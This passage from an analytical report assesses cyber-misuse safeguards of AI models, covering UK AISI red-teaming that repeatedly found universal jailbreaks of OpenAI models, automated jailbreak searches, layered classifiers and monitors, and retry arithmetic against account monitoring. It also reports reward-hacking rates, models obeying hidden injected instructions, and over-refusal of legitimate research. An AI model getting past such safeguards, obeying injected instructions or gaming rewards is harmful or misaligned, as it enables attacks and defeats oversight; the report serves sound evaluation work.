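| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 2 at first, and 3 once the press had described it |

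A capability gain of zero gives the case the lowest rating on either scale, almost regardless of the other three scores. If the officials who spoke to Fox Business were right, the capability gain would be 3 and the case would be among the more serious ones. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about what the technique could do on difficult code, which nobody has measured publicly.

Anthropic drafted the scale immediately after the dispute and had an obvious interest in one that would clear its own product. The emphasis on capability gain is still sensible, because blocking help in Fable protects few people if an attacker can get the same help from a model with no safeguards. Anthropic's draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been serious, but it would score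 zero now that every scanner can detect the flaw.

A careless developer can make jailbreaks of other developers' models rate as less severe. If a rival releases a strong model with weak safeguards, the abilities Fable's classifiers block become widely available, and the rating for bypassing those classifiers falls toward zero, even though Fable hasn't changed. The rating may accurately measure the additional risk from one jailbreak, but it would be a poor measure of whether a developer's safeguards work.

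### Tests after the repair

FAR.AI's July tests, which found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, covered cybersecurity and drew on more than 60 publicly documented techniques, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). This is good evidence that known techniques no longer get Fable to comply with a broad range of harmful requests. But the tests would probably have missed a bypass like Amazon's. An attack counted only if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area, and asking for repairs would not work for requests such as writing ransomware.

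Newer versions have had less relevant testing. On December 1, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes Claude Fable 5.2. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives Fable 5.2 a rate of 4.1% for *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 0.8%. When malicious instructions were hidden in material the models read, Google's two best models followed them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's had slightly higher rates.

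Neither result shows whether a user can get Fable 5.2 to do forbidden cyber work. Reward hacking concerns a model's conduct on permitted tasks, and hidden instructions come from someone other than the user. The tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but that finding covers models in general and a different area of misuse. There seems to be no public test of cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5.1 or 5.2, so outsiders can't tell whether they still block Amazon's technique, or whether they now refuse fewer ordinary repairs.

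## Government tests of OpenAI's cyber safeguards

Under a voluntary agreement with OpenAI, UK AISI has tested the company's cyber safeguards by attacking them. OpenAI has published some of the results, so outsiders know more about these safeguards than about those of the newest Fable models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes earlier joint tests of safeguards against biological misuse, while the 2026 tests discussed here concerned hacking.

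### GPT-5.5 and the six-hour jailbreak

In spring 2026, UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. The result covers only those requests. But because OpenAI had labelled them malicious, there could be no dispute about whether the unblocked work was harmful, as there was after Amazon's bypass of Fable.

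OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. According to The Decoder, the problem was in the deployed version, while Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* doesn't specify where it was. The updates may have worked, but nobody seems to have published an independent check of them, so the last public result for these safeguards is a complete failure.

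### The layers around GPT-5.6

OpenAI gave its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners on June 26. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the US government had asked for this limited release. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9. The largest version is called Sol.

OpenAI's rules for cyber work depend largely on scale and independence. A person may use the model to look for flaws in code, but an ordinary user may not set it to hunt for flaws by itself over a long session, or to chain exploits together. One message can look the same in both cases, so the safeguards need to follow the whole conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes these layers:

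| Layer | How it works | Published evidence for cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model itself declines | Sol refused 59% of a set of jailbreak prompts |
| Classifiers and monitor | Fast classifiers, some of which read the model's activations, pick out suspicious content. A reasoning model then decides whether to block it | Caught 80.6% of a deliberately difficult set of examples |
| Account monitoring | Automated systems look for patterns across conversations. OpenAI can restrict or ban the account | No figures |
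| Verified access | Vetted defenders get help that other users don't | Completion of exploit demonstrations rose from 5% to 90% |

The refusal figure comes from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for which OpenAI tested the models without their other safeguards. Attacking models had written the prompts to break earlier GPT models, so a low refusal rate was to be expected, and the figure doesn't show how often the models refuse in ordinary traffic. Sol refused only 10.3% of severe biology requests in the same style. The monitor, by contrast, did better on biology than on cyber, catching 94.8% of difficult biology examples but missing nearly a fifth of the cyber ones.

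If the two layers failed independently, about 8% of difficult cyber requests would get past both (0.41 × 0.194). A determined attacker would probably succeed more often, because they can keep adjusting a prompt until it gets past both layers. The 8% estimate also combines rates from two different test sets.

A separate experiment isolates the blocking system better. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of computing on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, measured in A100 GPUs. One such chip would need 80 years to do the same work. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws:

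| Condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, all safeguards on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. Blocking stopped nearly nine-tenths of what the jailbroken model would otherwise have achieved, and the repair stopped the rest. The experiment reveals little about trained refusal, because the model evidently solved these tasks without a jailbreak too. The result of zero after the repair applies to only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about.

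Account monitoring is the hardest layer to assess. It could greatly hinder someone who needs hundreds of attempts, but a test can't measure that effect if the tester's account stays open after every flagged attempt.

The results from verified access are the best evidence that safeguards, rather than a lack of skill, limit GPT-5.6. Under the default safeguards, Sol completed 5% of tasks that asked for a demonstration exploit. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's setting for verified defenders, it completed 90%. For simulated attacks of the kind defenders run against their own systems, the figure rose from 8% to 66%. This is close to comparing one model with and without its steering, which outsiders could never do for Fable's hidden limits. A criminal who takes over a verified account may not need a jailbreak, which is one reason OpenAI requires extra account security from individual members.

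### Every round produced a jailbreak

UK AISI and OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards after each one. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to the July launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long agent tasks in finding flaws and developing exploits. The jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's skill on public hacking benchmarks.

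OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. This account comes from OpenAI, which had no obvious reason to make its safeguards look worse than they were.

The testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker gets little of this information. But OpenAI's automated search had the same kind of access, plus 80 years of chip time, and its best attack solved 10% of the CyberGym tasks. Withstanding a large automated search is therefore weak evidence that safeguards are robust, at least until automated attackers become as good as people.

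FAR.AI looked for a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in July and found none. This is compatible with the results above, because only UK AISI's testers adapted their attacks to the model's replies, and OpenAI had been repairing the safeguards in the meantime. Together, the tests suggest that GPT-5.6 resists basic jailbreaks well but is vulnerable to skilled, persistent attackers.

OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model. OpenAI argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially. That is true only if a failure ends the attempt. Suppose each try has a 50% chance of success and the attack takes 100 turns. An attacker who can retry each turn needs about 200 tries on average, which is tedious but possible. An attacker who loses the account after one failure has a $0.5^{100}$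 chance of finishing, which is practically zero. The argument therefore depends heavily on account monitoring, the layer with no published figures. A universal jailbreak works whether or not the attacker can retry, since nearly every turn then succeeds.

### What an hour of expert work measures

An attack success rate depends on which attacks the tester used. The time experts need to find a working attack better reflects how much effort an attacker needs, which is what a developer wants to know. That time can also keep rising from one model to the next even if experts eventually break them all, so it can show progress that a verdict of "broken" would not.

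The time needed to find a universal jailbreak depends partly on the testers' skill. A jailbreak that takes professionals six hours might take a competent programmer weeks, or the programmer might never find it. Testers also need less time if they get feedback from the classifiers, and more if "universal" is defined more strictly. Comparing two models by hours is fair only if these conditions are the same for both.

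One result also carries a lot of luck. If experts come across jailbreaks at random, at a steady average rate, the chance of finding one within $t$ hours is

$$P(T \leq t) = 1 - e^{-t/m}$$

where $m$ is the average time needed. A single success after six hours is compatible with an average anywhere from 1.6 to 237 hours, with 95% confidence. Real red-teaming is less random than this, but a developer who went from six hours to eight would have little to celebrate.

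A basic jailbreak is cheap to find as well as cheap to use. Six expert hours, by contrast, means that the obvious rewordings probably failed and that specialists had to study the system. However, the hours measure only the search. The finished jailbreak might be a page of text that anyone can paste, in which case one person's six hours serve every later user until the developer blocks it. (The severity scales drafted after the Fable dispute score discovery and use separately.)

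### From minutes to hours

In May 2024, UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, found that simple attacks worked on four leading models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that the attacks got harmful answers 90% to 100% of the time when the testers tried each one five times.

By December 2025, the time that experts at a UK government-backed body needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. They still broke every system. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Under the simple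 model above, two single results would differ by a factor of 39 or more about 5% of the time by chance, so this 42-fold rise is probably real.

Davies attributes models' increased resistance to jailbreaks to engineering effort rather than simply to greater capability. In his comparison, scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Engineering effort would explain the gap between domains, since a developer that works mainly on safeguards against biological weapons should see its best results there.

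Getting round GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards took six hours, close to the 2025 figure for biology, which may mean that work on safeguards had extended to hacking. Progress from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 is harder to find. OpenAI added classifiers and blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity, but UK AISI still often needed only hours to get round the safeguards. The newer safeguards may well have been stronger if the testers also had more access or experience, but "hours" is too vague to show it.

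### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

OpenAI turned to the model's own refusals with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. It had rated Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its framework. This rating means that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. OpenAI also trained a stricter refusal setting for accounts it considers higher risk.

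The table shows how often each model refused the jailbreak prompts without help from classifiers.

| Model | Cyber | Severe biology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 73.0% |

The comparison flatters the newer models somewhat, because the attackers had aimed the prompts at older ones. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training. Even if Astra refused every prompt from the other half, it must have refused at least 83% of these unfamiliar ones to reach 91.5% overall. This is better evidence of generalization than the past-tense repair of GPT-3.5 Turbo provided. (Luna, the smallest model, may owe some of its score to refusing too much in general, as OpenAI acknowledges.)

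A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough by itself to stop an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

In tests of Astra's whole system, jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer produced working exploits. OpenAI's own searches found some new jailbreaks, which it then worked to block, and four private testing companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria. Those criteria were demanding, since a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden work and was then judged on how much skill the model kept on ExploitBench. OpenAI's account of the jailbreak testing includes no result from UK AISI, the team that had broken GPT-5.6 in every round, which makes the good results less reassuring than they would have been with one.

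The gains didn't fully carry over to the next models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, along with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In early tests, both models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI responded by making them refuse more high-risk requests. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* credits the company with reporting the problem plainly but describes it as only partly mitigated. OpenAI also planned to limit the version with fewer cyber refusals to a smaller, separately approved group, under the name Daybreak Red.

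This wider margin hinders defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that the default limits block some legitimate research into software flaws and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber work.

On December 1, UK AISI published a test of what the models can do without safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The network had no human defenders, and a fault in its setup made the attack easier than intended. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has tighter safeguards. This reply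 addresses the danger to the public only if those safeguards work, and there seems to be no public government test of whether they do.

### The argument for releasing the models anyway

In July, OpenAI defended broad access to GPT-5.6 mainly by arguing that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on well-protected targets. It concluded that wide access would help defenders more than attackers, and that defenders should use the opportunity before it narrowed. OpenAI also argued that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so if a safeguard fails at one step, another can still stop the attack at a different step.

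This argument was always weaker for poorly protected targets. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts, up from 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI judged that, once inside, the model could attack small, poorly defended networks, which many real organizations have.

In July, OpenAI could say that even a jailbroken model would struggle against a well-protected system. Less than two months later, it rated Astra as Critical and could no longer rely on that premise. The case for broad release of Astra and its successors depends much more on the safeguards themselves, so OpenAI restricts the most advanced cyber work to approved users.

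Few critics seem to have answered the July argument directly. The Decoder called the GPT-5.5 jailbreak further proof of a serious weakness, and contrasted OpenAI's public release with Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to a small group. But it also suggested that Anthropic might have been too cautious. thezvi doubts that OpenAI's monitoring and alignment checks for GPT-6.2 would be enough "if it mattered most", though that remark is about models improving AI systems, not people jailbreaking them.

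A stronger objection, based on UK AISI's results, is that if skilled attackers can find a new universal jailbreak within hours, the protection depends on how quickly OpenAI notices and blocks it. For an attack that takes weeks, a jailbreak that goes unnoticed for a month could be much more useful than one that works for an afternoon. OpenAI has a round-the-clock rapid-response team but has not said how long jailbreaks typically keep working.
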